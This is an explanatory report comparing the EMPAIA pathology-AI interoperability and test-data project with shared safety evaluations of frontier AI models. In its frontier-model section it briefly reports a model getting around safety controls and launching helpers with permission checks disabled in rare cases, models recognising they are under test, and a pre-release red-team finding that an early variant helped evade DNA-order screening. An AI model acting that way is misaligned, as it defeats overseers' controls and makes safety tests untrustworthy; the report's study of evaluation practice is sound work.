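# Shared AI Testing in Digital Pathology as a Precedent for Common Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

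## How pathology software and frontier models are tested

EMPAIA, short for Ecosystem for Pathology Diagnostics with AI Assistance, was a publicly funded, German-led project that ran from 2019 to 2023. Pathologists, engineers and competing software companies used it to agree on how AI programs that analyse tissue images should connect to laboratory systems and how these programs should be tested. A non-profit association, EMPAIA International, continues the work. The project is a possible precedent for shared testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers run most of their safety tests themselves and often test different things. The comparison is this reference's own analysis.

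### From tissue sample to diagnosis

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue. When a doctor suspects prostate cancer, for example, a needle is used to take thin cores of tissue from the prostate. Laboratory staff preserve the cores in formalin, embed them in paraffin wax, cut them into very thin sections, mount the sections on glass slides and stain them so that the cells stand out. The pathologist then studies the slide under a microscope or, in a digital laboratory, studies a high-resolution scan of the complete slide, called a whole-slide image, on a screen.

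*Joining forces for pathology diagnostics with AI assistance* (Zerbe, Schwen and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory in which one system stores the scans, another keeps the case records, and a workstation displays the images to the pathologist. After a slide is scanned, an AI program receives the image through these systems and returns a result, such as an outlined region or a cell count. Whole-slide images are too big for most programs to process at once, so the software usually cuts them into small tiles, analyses each tile and combines the results.

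Every step in preparing and scanning a slide affects how the image looks. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler et al., 2022) lists differences in section thickness, staining solutions and scanner models, as well as biological differences between patients. If most of the cancer slides in a program's training data came from one scanner, the program may learn to recognize traces of that scanner instead of signs of cancer, and then do badly on slides from other scanners. Testers therefore score a program on a held-out test set of slides that its makers did not use to build it.

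Paige Prostate, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2021, is one example of pathology software. According to the product's *DEVICE* record in AccessGUDID, a US government database, the pathologist reviews the scan first. If the software then detects tissue suspicious for cancer, it gives the coordinates of the single spot most likely to be cancerous, and the pathologist looks again. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis, also drawing on the patient's history and perhaps on further laboratory work, as the trade publication MedTech Dive noted.

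This statement of task, users and conditions is the product's intended use. It covers only needle biopsies of the prostate prepared with one standard stain. The target population is all the images the product may be given in its intended use, and a test set is a sample of that population. A tester who knows the intended use therefore knows, at least roughly, which slides to collect.

### Scoring the software

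Testers score software against a reference standard, which is the set of answers they treat as correct. In pathology, these answers usually come from people, but two pathologists may read the same slide differently, and one pathologist may read it differently on another day. Homeyer and colleagues recommend that several observers from different hospitals or laboratories label the slides, and that testers record any disagreement that remains.

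Two numbers then summarise how often the software is right:

- Sensitivity = cancer slides that the software flags ÷ all cancer slides
- Specificity = benign slides that the software clears ÷ all benign slides

Tests need to measure both sensitivity and specificity, because a program that flagged every slide would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. MedTech Dive reported that Paige Prostate reached a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 99.3% in an independent test on 1,876 slides, though the testers criticized its handling of poor-quality scans.

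Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different one. A confidence interval is a range around the measured figure that is likely to contain the true value, usually at a confidence level of 95%. Smaller samples give wider intervals. Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA data, lists a test of whether Paige Prostate marks the right spot when operators and scanners change. The software marked the right spot on 53 of 55 slides, or 96.4%, with an interval from 87.7% to 99.0%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8.

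These figures all describe analytical performance, which is how accurate and reliable the output is compared with the reference standard. Regulators in the United States and the European Union also want evidence of clinical performance, meaning that the product brings a benefit in care. An accurate program can still fail to provide that benefit. When laboratories tried programs through EMPAIA, pathologists often had to outline a region and wait for the analysis. Many found this too slow, and Zerbe and colleagues report that some users drew regions too small to give a meaningful result.

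Paige Prostate had separate studies of the software alone and of pathologists using it. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* page lists a study of the software alone on 728 slides, 311 with cancer and 417 benign. For the other study, the FDA evaluated data from 16 pathologists who each read 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer, once without the software and once with it. The pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8% with the software, according to MobiHealthNews' *Paige receives FDA De Novo clearance for AI to detect prostate cancer*. The average pathologist therefore missed cancer on about 18 of the 171 slides without the software and on five or six with it.

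The gain of 7.3 percentage points has a confidence interval from 3.9 to 11.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity rose by 1.1 points, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 3.4, which includes no change. The 24% drop in false-positive diagnoses that MobiHealthNews also reported therefore deserves some caution. The study measured how well pathologists read slides and did not measure patient outcomes.

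### From training to release

A single frontier model, by contrast, may write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, describes how the company trained and tested one model. Anthropic first trained it on a large mix of internet text, other datasets and text from other models, then trained it further to act as an assistant with values the company had set out. During training, engineers saved snapshots and tested several of them. They also made a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, so that testers could see what the model could do when it did not refuse.

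Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users of Mythos face fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement in the next version. A test result therefore means little unless the tester states which version was tested.

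Some tests measure capability, or what the model can do. In these tests, developers are most concerned with abilities that could contribute to catastrophe, such as helping with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on the practices of the forum's member companies, describes three common approaches. Testers can compare a new model with an older one whose risk is known. They can look for a specific ability that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. They can also simulate a large part of a harmful project and compare how far people get with and without the model.

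The simulation, like the study of 16 pathologists, measures what a tool adds to human performance, but it is harder to carry out well. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked. But every team had the model, so Anthropic had only the participants' opinions on what people could have done without it. Seven of nine thought the task would have been impossible.

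Developers set thresholds in advance and decide whether a model has crossed them. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and the company treated it as having reached the lower threshold. Anthropic also considered the scores when assessing the higher threshold, but judged that the model fell short, largely because expert reviewers found that it offered few new ideas and made overly optimistic plans.

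A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote after its first year of testing, lists the usual methods: better prompts, different settings, further training on similar tasks, ways around the safeguards, and software that gives the model tools such as internet access. The institute tunes a model on one set of tasks and scores it on another, much as pathology testers hold back slides. It did not claim to have come close to bringing out any model's full abilities. Elicitation is far less of a problem for software such as Paige Prostate, because it takes in an image and returns one kind of output.

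Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic ran an automated audit for conduct such as ignoring explicit constraints or falsely claiming to have finished a task. It also monitored the model's work inside the company and found that the model got around safety controls or started helper programs with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of cases. OpenAI requires a model to go through an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a difficulty with no counterpart in pathology. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

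Other tests check a model's safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing by an independent evaluator, one that neither builds the model nor profits from the result. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several variants of the model, with and without safeguards. In one task, SecureBio asked the variants for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. The final report followed on 13 November, four days before the release. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a second line of defence, but the outside test led OpenAI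 to fix it before releasing the model.

Outside testers work quickly. The evaluation group METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own and otherwise relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. The AI Security Institute allows a few days for automated tests and up to several weeks for a full examination by experts.

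The developer publishes its findings in a system card, a report that accompanies the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, use inside the company, safeguards, and capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Comparing two companies' models is difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, and even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

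### What rivals can share

Competitors could reduce such differences by sharing a technical interface, recommendations on method, a test set or a tester. A company can take any one of these steps without the others.

EMPAIA published a technical interface that lets different pathology programs connect to the same system, along with software that automatically checks whether a program complies. Zerbe and colleagues report that the project had connected 14 programs from eight vendors by December 2023. The nearest equivalent for frontier models is Inspect, free software from the AI Security Institute for writing and running tests. An interface makes testing cheaper, but a company that adopts one can still choose every test itself.

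The paper by Homeyer and colleagues, from a committee that included vendors, recommends methods for testing well. The Frontier Model Forum report serves a similar purpose among frontier developers. Independent evaluators have a standard called AEF-1, which SecureBio used to review its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra. If two companies follow the same recommendations but use different test cases, their scores will still not be comparable.

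A shared test set gives every product the same cases. Frontier developers already have some, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions with images that appears in the reports on both Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, while SecureBio reports about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, excluding questions the model refused to answer. Nobody can tell from these numbers which model knows more virology. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. A common test set needs a common evaluation protocol, with written rules on model access, tools, number of attempts, scoring and reporting.

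A shared tester applies one protocol to every developer's products. EMPAIA started a validation service for pathology software, and Homeyer and colleagues say that, ideally, a body without conflicts of interest would run the evaluation on unpublished slides. The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models from several companies, but it warned in its first year that the science was too young for such tests to certify a model as safe.

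Pathology vendors came to share some of each, to differing degrees. Could frontier developers do the same? And would a common test be as informative for a general-purpose model as for a program with one job?

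## How EMPAIA brought competing vendors together

### A government competition

In 2019 the German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy ran a competition for AI platforms that could help whole sectors of the economy, called "Artificial Intelligence as a Driver for Economically Relevant Ecosystems". DFKI, a German AI research centre involved in some of the winning projects, describes it as a first step in carrying out the government's AI strategy. Applicants submitted more than 130 ideas, in fields from farming to construction. EMPAIA was among the 35 that reached the competitive phase, according to Fraunhofer MEVIS (2019), a digital medicine research institute in the EMPAIA group. That September the ministry named EMPAIA one of 16 winners.

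The group had started recruiting before it won. In June 2019 it took a booth at the annual meeting of the German Society of Pathology in Frankfurt, where it invited pathologists and companies to join. The consortium then consisted of the Institute of Pathology at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, Fraunhofer MEVIS and a start-up called MindPeak. When the work was about to begin in September 2020, Charité's *Plattform für KI in der Diagnostik* (2020) listed the members as Charité, Fraunhofer MEVIS, a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, the company Vitasystems and QuIP, a quality-assurance company for pathology. MindPeak was no longer listed. The companies that later helped design the interface did so as associated partners.

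The consortium received €11.4 million over three years, of which about €4.6 million went to Charité. It originally planned a marketplace where doctors could find certified AI programs and compare how they handled the same problem. Developers would get access to images to validate their products. The consortium meant to start with tissue and then move on to radiology. Peter Hufnagl of Charité, who coordinated the project, said at the time that medicine could hardly use AI's potential because it lacked infrastructure and standards and the legal position was unclear. In a chapter published by bifg (2020), the research institute of a German health insurer, he expected trials to begin in 2021 and the industry partners to introduce the results widely after that.

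Austria funded a sister project at the Medical University of Graz, which ran from July 2020 to June 2023. According to the funding agency's record, FFG's *EMPAIA*, the project aimed to study how medical experts explain their decisions, measure the quality of explanations, and build screens where an expert could ask why a program had reached its result. Zerbe and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is the fullest account of EMPAIA, report that the pathologists they surveyed preferred explanations close to what another pathologist would give, and that some misread the explanations accompanying regions the software had outlined.

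EMPAIA's core team had 25 members, including pathologists, computer scientists, mathematicians, technicians and designers. A much larger network around the team grew from 26 to 59 commercial partners, while the number of associations in it stayed at five. The companies included makers of AI programs, laboratory software and scanners, as well as pharmaceutical firms.

### The problem the vendors shared

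A company that wanted to sell a program for counting tumour cells had to make it work in laboratories that had bought their systems from different suppliers. Some of these systems had their own interface for AI programs, but many had none. Scanner makers also stored whole-slide images in their own file formats. The company therefore had to adapt its program repeatedly, which raised its costs and delayed the product.

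If 14 programs each have to run on four laboratory systems, and every pair needs its own connection, engineers must build 56 connections. With a common interface they need 18, one for each program and one for each system.

Such cooperation is called pre-competitive because rivals work together on something they all need and none sells as its advantage. Zerbe and colleagues say the industry was interested in EMPAIA because all the companies faced "more or less the same problems". They compare the interface to USB in consumer electronics and to DICOM, the standard that lets medical imaging equipment from different manufacturers exchange images. A vendor that adopted the interface could still compete on accuracy, speed or price.

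*EMPAIA App interface* (Romberg, Strohmenger and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface with three parts. The first is a standard format in which a vendor describes what its program does, including the input it needs and the output it returns. The second is a way to install and run the program. Each program comes in a container, a package that includes the software and everything it needs to run, so that it works the same way on different computers. The third is a set of web commands that the program and the laboratory's system use to exchange data.

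Suppose a pathologist opens a slide, outlines a region and asks for a cell count. The laboratory's system starts the container, and the program uses the standard commands to request the outlined part of the image. It counts the cells and returns the result in a form the system can display. The program's vendor does not need to know which company made the scanner or the viewer.

Five commercial vendors adapted their products to an early version and suggested improvements. Romberg and colleagues concluded that vendors could adapt existing products with little effort. Outside developers used EMPAIA's documentation and the automatic compliance checks in its free test suite to connect their programs without further advice. The checks cover only the connection, so a program that counts the wrong cells could still pass.

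To show the interface at work, the team built a prototype called the EMPAIA Platform, with a slide viewer, data storage and the other components a laboratory would need. It released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including companies, use, change and sell the software with very few conditions. *The vendor-agnostic EMPAIA platform for integrating AI applications into digital pathology infrastructures* (Jansen, Lindequist and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways for makers of laboratory systems to adopt the interface. They could copy parts of the platform into their own products or write their own software to the published specification, and neither option required them to buy anything from EMPAIA or a competitor.

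### From a minimal version to 14 programs

The platform would be useless unless companies adopted it, so the team began by asking AI companies what their products required. It used the answers to choose a small set of features that would meet the minimum needs of many products already on sale. The first version could only analyse regions that a user had drawn by hand, but it came out quickly, and vendors could build working prototypes on it and report what was missing. The team then added more kinds of annotation, more settings and the option of analysing a slide before the pathologist opens it.

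The products differed more than the team had expected. Some were Windows programs for a single computer, while others ran on Linux in the cloud. Some could open the scanners' image files themselves, while others relied on the host system. The team used containers to handle the first difference. To handle the second, it built the platform from separate modules, so that the platform could supply whatever function a program lacked.

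EMPAIA had planned to give all programs a single user interface, but dropped the idea after experts on medical regulation advised that vendors would need to supply their own. A vendor usually validates an AI model as part of the whole diagnostic workflow, including the screen that shows the results and any steps the user takes there, such as choosing an area for closer analysis. For example, the study in which 16 pathologists read slides with and without Paige Prostate measured the combined effect of the program and the way it presented its findings. If every laboratory system showed the findings differently, the vendor might need new evidence for each one.

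The team therefore changed the design so that a vendor could package its own screen with its program and show it inside the laboratory's viewer. This may reduce the regulatory work when a vendor moves into a new system, but a pathologist who uses several programs must learn several screens. Zerbe and colleagues want later studies to examine how similar the screens should be. They also recommend that programs use the same colour scales to mark the areas that influenced a result, since inconsistent colours could confuse users.

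Later changes go through a public procedure. Anyone interested in the platform can join the EMPAIA Community Group, an online forum where members discuss formal written proposals for extensions. One proposal would move the interface towards DICOMweb, the web version of the DICOM standard. The team had first designed its own way of reading image files because most laboratories still used the scanner makers' formats. This allowed a quick start but did not suit DICOM especially well. Another proposal would let programs lay a detailed map over the slide, for example to show which areas had influenced a result.

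By December 2023 the team had reached 14 programs from eight companies, up from 11 programs from six companies in an earlier version of the paper. Four international makers of pathology software were also adding the interface to their products. Zerbe and colleagues hope that a growing catalogue of programs will persuade more makers of pathology software to join, which would attract more AI companies.

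Eight companies is a modest number compared with 59 commercial partners, although the partners included scanner makers and pharmaceutical firms that may have had no program to connect. The 14 programs ran on EMPAIA's own prototype, and the four makers of commercial systems had not yet finished their work. This is good evidence that competing vendors will adapt their products to a common interface, but much weaker evidence that laboratories could use those products in daily work, which Hufnagl had expected to follow the trials.

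### Trials in laboratories

EMPAIA tried the platform in pathology laboratories that it called reference centres. This report uses a count of 16, from the overview of the network in Zerbe and colleagues' paper. The paper's abstract mentions 14 laboratories, and its list of seven university hospitals, two hospital chains and six private practice groups adds up to 15. The project's final report, *EMPAIA* (2024), also gives 15.

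The centres were at very different stages of going digital. Each could access the platform either through EMPAIA's cloud or on its own computers. The platform included a simple slide-management program, so a centre could start before engineers had linked the platform to its case records. This program removed patients' identities before any images left the laboratory. Some of the AI programs had European approval as diagnostic products, while others were for research only or had no approval. For legal and licensing reasons, the centres could not use any of them to treat patients.

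Pathologists, researchers and medical students compared their own assessment of the tissue with one made with the software's help. They made the unaided assessment with a microscope or on a screen, depending on their centre's preference. They then reported whether the results seemed correct, how easy the program was to use and what had gone wrong. The team wanted comments that vendors could act on, and Zerbe and colleagues describe the outcome as "anecdotal results rather than unbiased quantitative performance data". Nobody can calculate a program's sensitivity or specificity from these reports, or rank the programs.

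The comments were still useful to the vendors. One program gave obviously inadequate results in several laboratories. Another did so in only one, possibly because it could not handle images from that laboratory's scanner. Users criticised a third because it did not yet calculate the quantities they needed for a diagnosis, and a fourth because it was hard to use. They praised one program for detecting and measuring weak signals that the human eye could barely see. EMPAIA passed the complaints and requests on to the companies.

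Some complaints applied more widely. Users found it tedious to correct a program's mistakes by hand. They distrusted results that did not correspond to features they would check themselves, such as glands. They also saw little use in a program that was not connected to the system holding their case records, and the trials had not yet included that connection.

EMPAIA's final report is more positive than the paper. According to the report's abstract, "comprehensive user studies" confirmed that the programs were practical and useful. The feedback that Zerbe and colleagues describe does not support so firm a conclusion, because the trials' design could not have confirmed it.

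Most of the published record of EMPAIA comes from its own members and their institutions, so readers should treat its account of the project's success with some caution. Two of the paper's 20 authors, Sarah Schmell and Falk Zakrzewski, state in its declaration of interests that they work for a vendor with a program in the evaluation. They are also two of the three people the paper credits with the investigation. This is less troubling than it would be in a study that ranked products, and the paper reports failures and delays at some length.

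### What slowed the project

The team had underestimated how firmly companies would hold on to their own technology. A vendor may benefit from an interface that works only with its own products and those of chosen partners, because customers then find it harder to switch. The shared problem therefore burdened some companies less than others. Zerbe and colleagues do not name the companies that resisted.

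Vendors also suspected that EMPAIA would become a competitor, and they had some reason to, since the consortium had announced a marketplace and was building a platform with its own slide viewer. The team put considerable effort into repeating that "we are not selling anything" and showing that it worked with many vendors. It gave away its software and teaching materials partly to make the same point.

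Teaching was a sizeable part of the work. Under the name EMPAIA Academy, the project ran free half-day online courses that taught pathologists how AI programs are built and software specialists how a pathology laboratory works. It also held practical workshops at the European Congress on Digital Pathology in 2022 and 2023. For vendors, the team published advice on turning a prototype into an approved product and kept an online list of pathology programs with their regulatory status. The members of the committee on test data came from the same network. In late 2022, the project started its validation service.

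Problems with buying and installing computers at the laboratories delayed the reference centres for a long time. Public hospitals had to follow European, national and local tendering rules, even for a research project. The COVID-19 pandemic had also made equipment scarce, and engineers then had to integrate it into each hospital's network.

Data protection caused further trouble. Before using EMPAIA's cloud, centres had to agree with the project on how to transfer anonymised images securely. Some centres refused to use the cloud at all, although the AI programs received no names or case numbers. Several vendors offered their programs only through the cloud, so they lost possible customers among these centres, which went without tools that might have helped them. A common technical interface could not resolve this disagreement over where patient data may go.

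When a centre was finally ready, its pathologists had little time for testing and took part only if the effort was reasonable. The project had to have them test the platform before it was finished, which could leave them with a poor opinion of AI in general, even when the team had explained that work was still under way. Improvements arrived late, and this may have made some pathologists less willing to help with the next round.

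### After the public funding

Members of the public project founded the Berlin-based association EMPAIA International to maintain the interface and bring it closer to established standards such as DICOM. Zerbe and colleagues list its sources of income as membership fees, publicly funded research projects and services to members. The services include comparing scanners, supplying validation data and helping companies implement the interface.

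The project could tell vendors that it was selling nothing, but the association depends partly on fees from companies and on services it sells them. It promises to stay neutral and is open to everyone in the field, but it will have to show that members who pay for its help get no advantage when it also supplies the data for testing their products.

The association's leaders appealed for members in 2024. In *EMPAIA International e. V.*, Hufnagl, Müller and Zerbe (2024) announced plans for committees on legal questions, validation and patient empowerment. They said pharmaceutical companies would benefit most from common standards, because these companies lack data on how well their targeted drugs work in everyday care. The association hoped to win the companies' support by developing tools to monitor diagnostic products already on the market.

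There is less evidence of what the association has done since then. It signed a memorandum of understanding with BBMRI-ERIC, a European research organisation that links biobanks, which store tissue and other samples. BBMRI-ERIC's announcement is undated but refers readers to a work programme for 2025–2027. Hufnagl, who heads the association's board, said the two organisations could work together on validation datasets, common procedures and data exchange between biobanks and pathology institutes. The memorandum is a statement of intent, and the announcement mentions no finished dataset. BBMRI-ERIC also lists the association as a partner for AI interfaces and test suites in its work on a standard way to describe pathology images.

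Members of the original team have also stayed active in the wider debate on standards. In 2025 Norman Zerbe co-wrote *Maintaining and broadening DICOM adoption in digital pathology* (Yousif, Napora and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Peter Gershkovich, who had argued that DICOM was too monolithic for modern software that runs in the cloud and uses AI. In *The path forward*, the editors of the journal that hosted the exchange recommended keeping DICOM as the basis for exchanging images while adding to it in modules. EMPAIA's proposal to adopt DICOMweb would fit that advice.

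No single approach has won general acceptance. In *Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology*, another group presents its own open-source framework for connecting AI models to laboratory systems. The paper observes that the vast majority of published AI tools are rarely used in clinical practice. It attributes this partly to the small number of fully digital departments and the lack of clinical validation and regulatory approval. Chauhan, Parwani and colleagues (2026) assessed the field from outside EMPAIA in *The critical role of standards for AI in digital pathology*, a concept paper of the Digital Pathology Association. They found that it still "suffers from a lack of coordinated and adopted standards", more than two years after EMPAIA had connected its 14 programs.

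## What the EMPAIA committee recommended for test data

EMPAIA also worked on how vendors should test their products, because a program that connects properly to a laboratory's systems can still give wrong answers. *EMPAIA*, a project page of the DAI-Labor at the Technical University of Berlin, describes committees on several themes, including legal requirements, AI ethics, and validation and certification. More than 40 people joined the validation committee. Zerbe and colleagues say its members included pathologists and representatives of companies that make AI programs, laboratory software and scanners. The committee met regularly by video, reviewed the literature and discussed what a good test dataset should contain.

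The committee's advice appeared in 2022 in a paper by Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues. The preprint, *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), lists 30 authors and their affiliations. Nine worked at companies (Mindpeak, Tribun Health, Olympus Soft Imaging Solutions, MoticEurope, QuIP and Lakera), and the others worked at universities, hospitals and research institutes.

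The vendors' staff thus helped write advice that would make their own tests slower and more expensive. But vendors also needed guidance, because regulators wanted good test data without explaining in detail what that meant. Homeyer and colleagues add that a thorough evaluation can help sell a program, since pathologists want to know how often they will have to correct it. The paper sets no pass mark and no minimum number of patients or hospitals, which may have made it easier for competitors to agree.

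### Deciding which images count

The first step is to state the intended use, including any limits on the images, such as a particular stain. All later steps depend on it, because it determines what the test set should represent.

The vendor then describes the target population, meaning all the images the program may meet in that use. Homeyer and colleagues divide the variation among these images into three kinds:

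- Biological variation comes from the patients. Tumours of the same type can look different in two people, in two parts of one organ or at two stages of the disease. Patients may also have other illnesses or a rare form of the disease.
- Technical variation comes from the laboratory. Sections may be torn, folded or too thick, and slides may carry air bubbles, fingerprints or pen marks. Scanners differ in focus, lighting and image compression.
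- Observer variation comes from the people who supply the reference standard. They differ in training and experience, and some images are truly ambiguous.

A test set that lacks one of these sources of variation cannot reveal how the program copes with it.

The boundary of the target population can be hard to define. The paper illustrates this with an image of breast tissue shown with increasing amounts of blur. The first version is clearly usable and the last clearly useless, but there is no obvious cutoff between them. The committee advises vendors to define the population before collecting any data and to give examples of images on both sides of the boundary. Otherwise a tester could decide, after seeing the results, that the slides a program got wrong had been unsuitable for the test.

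### Collecting and labelling the slides

The EMPAIA committee recommended that test data include everything that comes up in normal laboratory work. One way is to take all the cases from a set period, such as a year. If people choose the slides by hand, they may prefer clear, typical examples and make the test too easy. The cases should come from several laboratories in different countries, because laboratories differ in their patients, equipment and procedures. Testers should take the images at the point in the workflow where the program would receive them. For example, if a laboratory normally rejects blurred scans first, the test should use only the scans that pass that check.

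Homeyer and colleagues prefer that testers write a protocol and then collect new cases under it. Existing collections were usually assembled for another purpose, and their selection of cases may be biased in ways that are hard to correct later.

Researchers often test their programs differently. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* (Arun, Grosheva and colleagues, 2025) found 239 papers on the development and validation of programs for diagnosing lung cancer. Only about 10% described a test on data from a separate source. Of the 22 such studies in the review, ten used existing records and a case-control design, in which researchers gather patients with and without the disease separately. This design can leave out people with early or mild disease, who are often the hardest to diagnose. The review found no completed study that followed a group of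 patients forward in time.

People with experience of the diagnostic task then label the slides. The committee wanted observers from different hospitals so that the habits of one person or department do not become the standard of truth. Homeyer and colleagues suggest that observers meet to try to reach a consensus. If they still disagree, testers should record why, for instance because the sample was poor, and take the disagreement into account when scoring the program. Software can speed up labelling but may introduce errors, so people need to check the labels.

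The committee recommended that testers remove only images that fall outside the program's intended use. They should not exclude a slide for a tissue fold or an unusual-looking tumour if such slides will occur in practice. Automated tools can find blurred images or air bubbles, but the committee did not consider these tools mature enough to use without supervision.

They also reject artificial images as a substitute for real ones. Developers often rotate images, change their colours or generate new ones to help train a program, but these methods rest on simplified models of how slides vary, so they could bias a test. Arun and colleagues are more permissive, listing such techniques among the ways to add technical diversity to a test set and suggesting that they could be particularly valuable for rare cancers. The stricter rule is better for estimating how a program will perform in practice.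 Adding artificial blur tests whether a program tolerates blur without measuring how often it occurs in real laboratories, and rotating a slide image does not add data from another patient.

### How many cases a test needs

The size of the test set determines how precise the result can be. Homeyer and colleagues advise testers to choose the largest sampling error they can accept and calculate the number of cases before they start collecting. The paper refers readers to several methods and to presize, a free program that carries out the calculations. For a proportion such as sensitivity, a common approximation is:

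n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of positive cases, such as patients with cancer, and p is the sensitivity the tester expects. The margin d is the distance from the estimate to either end of the confidence interval, and 1.96 corresponds to a confidence level of 95%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, as they would be if each came from a different, randomly chosen patient.

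Suppose a tester expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to know it to within 3 percentage points. Then n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03², which is just over 384, so the tester needs 385 positive cases. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

These are only the positive cases. A tester who takes every case over a period will also collect many without the disease. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* accounts for this by dividing the result by the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive. If one case in five has cancer, the tester must collect about 1,925 cases to obtain 385 with cancer. Specificity needs a separate calculation based on the negative cases.

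The simple formula slightly underestimates the number of positive cases needed. For a sensitivity of 90%, it gives 385 cases for a margin of 3 percentage points and 139 for a margin of 5. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a set of recommendations for evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, lists 417 and 158.

### When a good average hides a failure

A program with a high overall score may still do badly on some kinds of patient. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. Their examples come from X-rays, but Homeyer and colleagues apply the idea to pathology.

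One program found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. When a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, the program's sensitivity on the subtle ones was only 90.0%. There were just 38 of these, so they hardly affected the average. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because 38 cases give a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points on either side.

A second program looked for pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung. The researchers measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The program's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, and 0.77 for those without one.

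In the test set, 80% of the positive images showed a chest drain, the usual treatment for a pneumothorax. The program therefore did better on patients who had already been treated than on those who still needed help. A regulator who saw only the overall figure would have missed this difference.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list and label the important subsets in advance, but they may leave one out. They can also look for a pattern in the program's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains, but they may miss a rare failure. Finally, software can sort the images into clusters and show which have the most errors. In the pneumothorax test, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. Clustering did not usefully separate the subsets in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

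Homeyer and colleagues recommend that testers choose relevant subsets, such as age groups, disease types or scanner models, and report a separate result for each. Testers therefore need to record these details for every slide. Subset results will not reveal every failure because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, the groups in which medical programs fail do not always match the information that developers have.

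Each subset also needs enough cases. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs 139 positive cases from that subset. If the subset makes up 5% of all positive cases, the tester must collect about 2,780 positive cases to find them. The table shows how quickly the numbers grow.

| Expected sensitivity | Margin on either side | Positive cases needed | Total positives needed to measure a 5% subset this precisely |
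|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 points | 385 | 7,700 |
| 90% | 5 points | 139 | 2,780 |
| 95% | 3 points | 203 | 4,060 |
| 95% | 5 points | 73 | 1,460 |

A tester could save work by searching specifically for 139 cases of the rare type, but these should form a separate sample. Adding them to the main set would overrepresent the rare type and distort the overall score.

### Looking for bias

A large test set can still misrepresent the target population. Homeyer and colleagues advise testers to compare the test set with that population, for example by checking whether patients' ages and diagnoses are similarly distributed in both. Within a subset, such as slides from older patients, other features should vary as they normally would. If all those slides came from one scanner, a tester could not tell whether age or the scanner had caused a poor result.

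Bias in the images themselves is harder to find. In one check, researchers cut the tumour out of every image and train a simple program on what is left. If the program still recognises cancer better than chance, something other than the tumour in the images is correlated with the diagnosis.

### Keeping development and test data apart

A test should show how a program performs on patients who were not in its training data. The simplest mistake is to cut whole-slide images into tiles and divide the tiles at random between training and testing. Tiles from one patient then end up in both sets, and the program can score well by recognising that patient's tissue.

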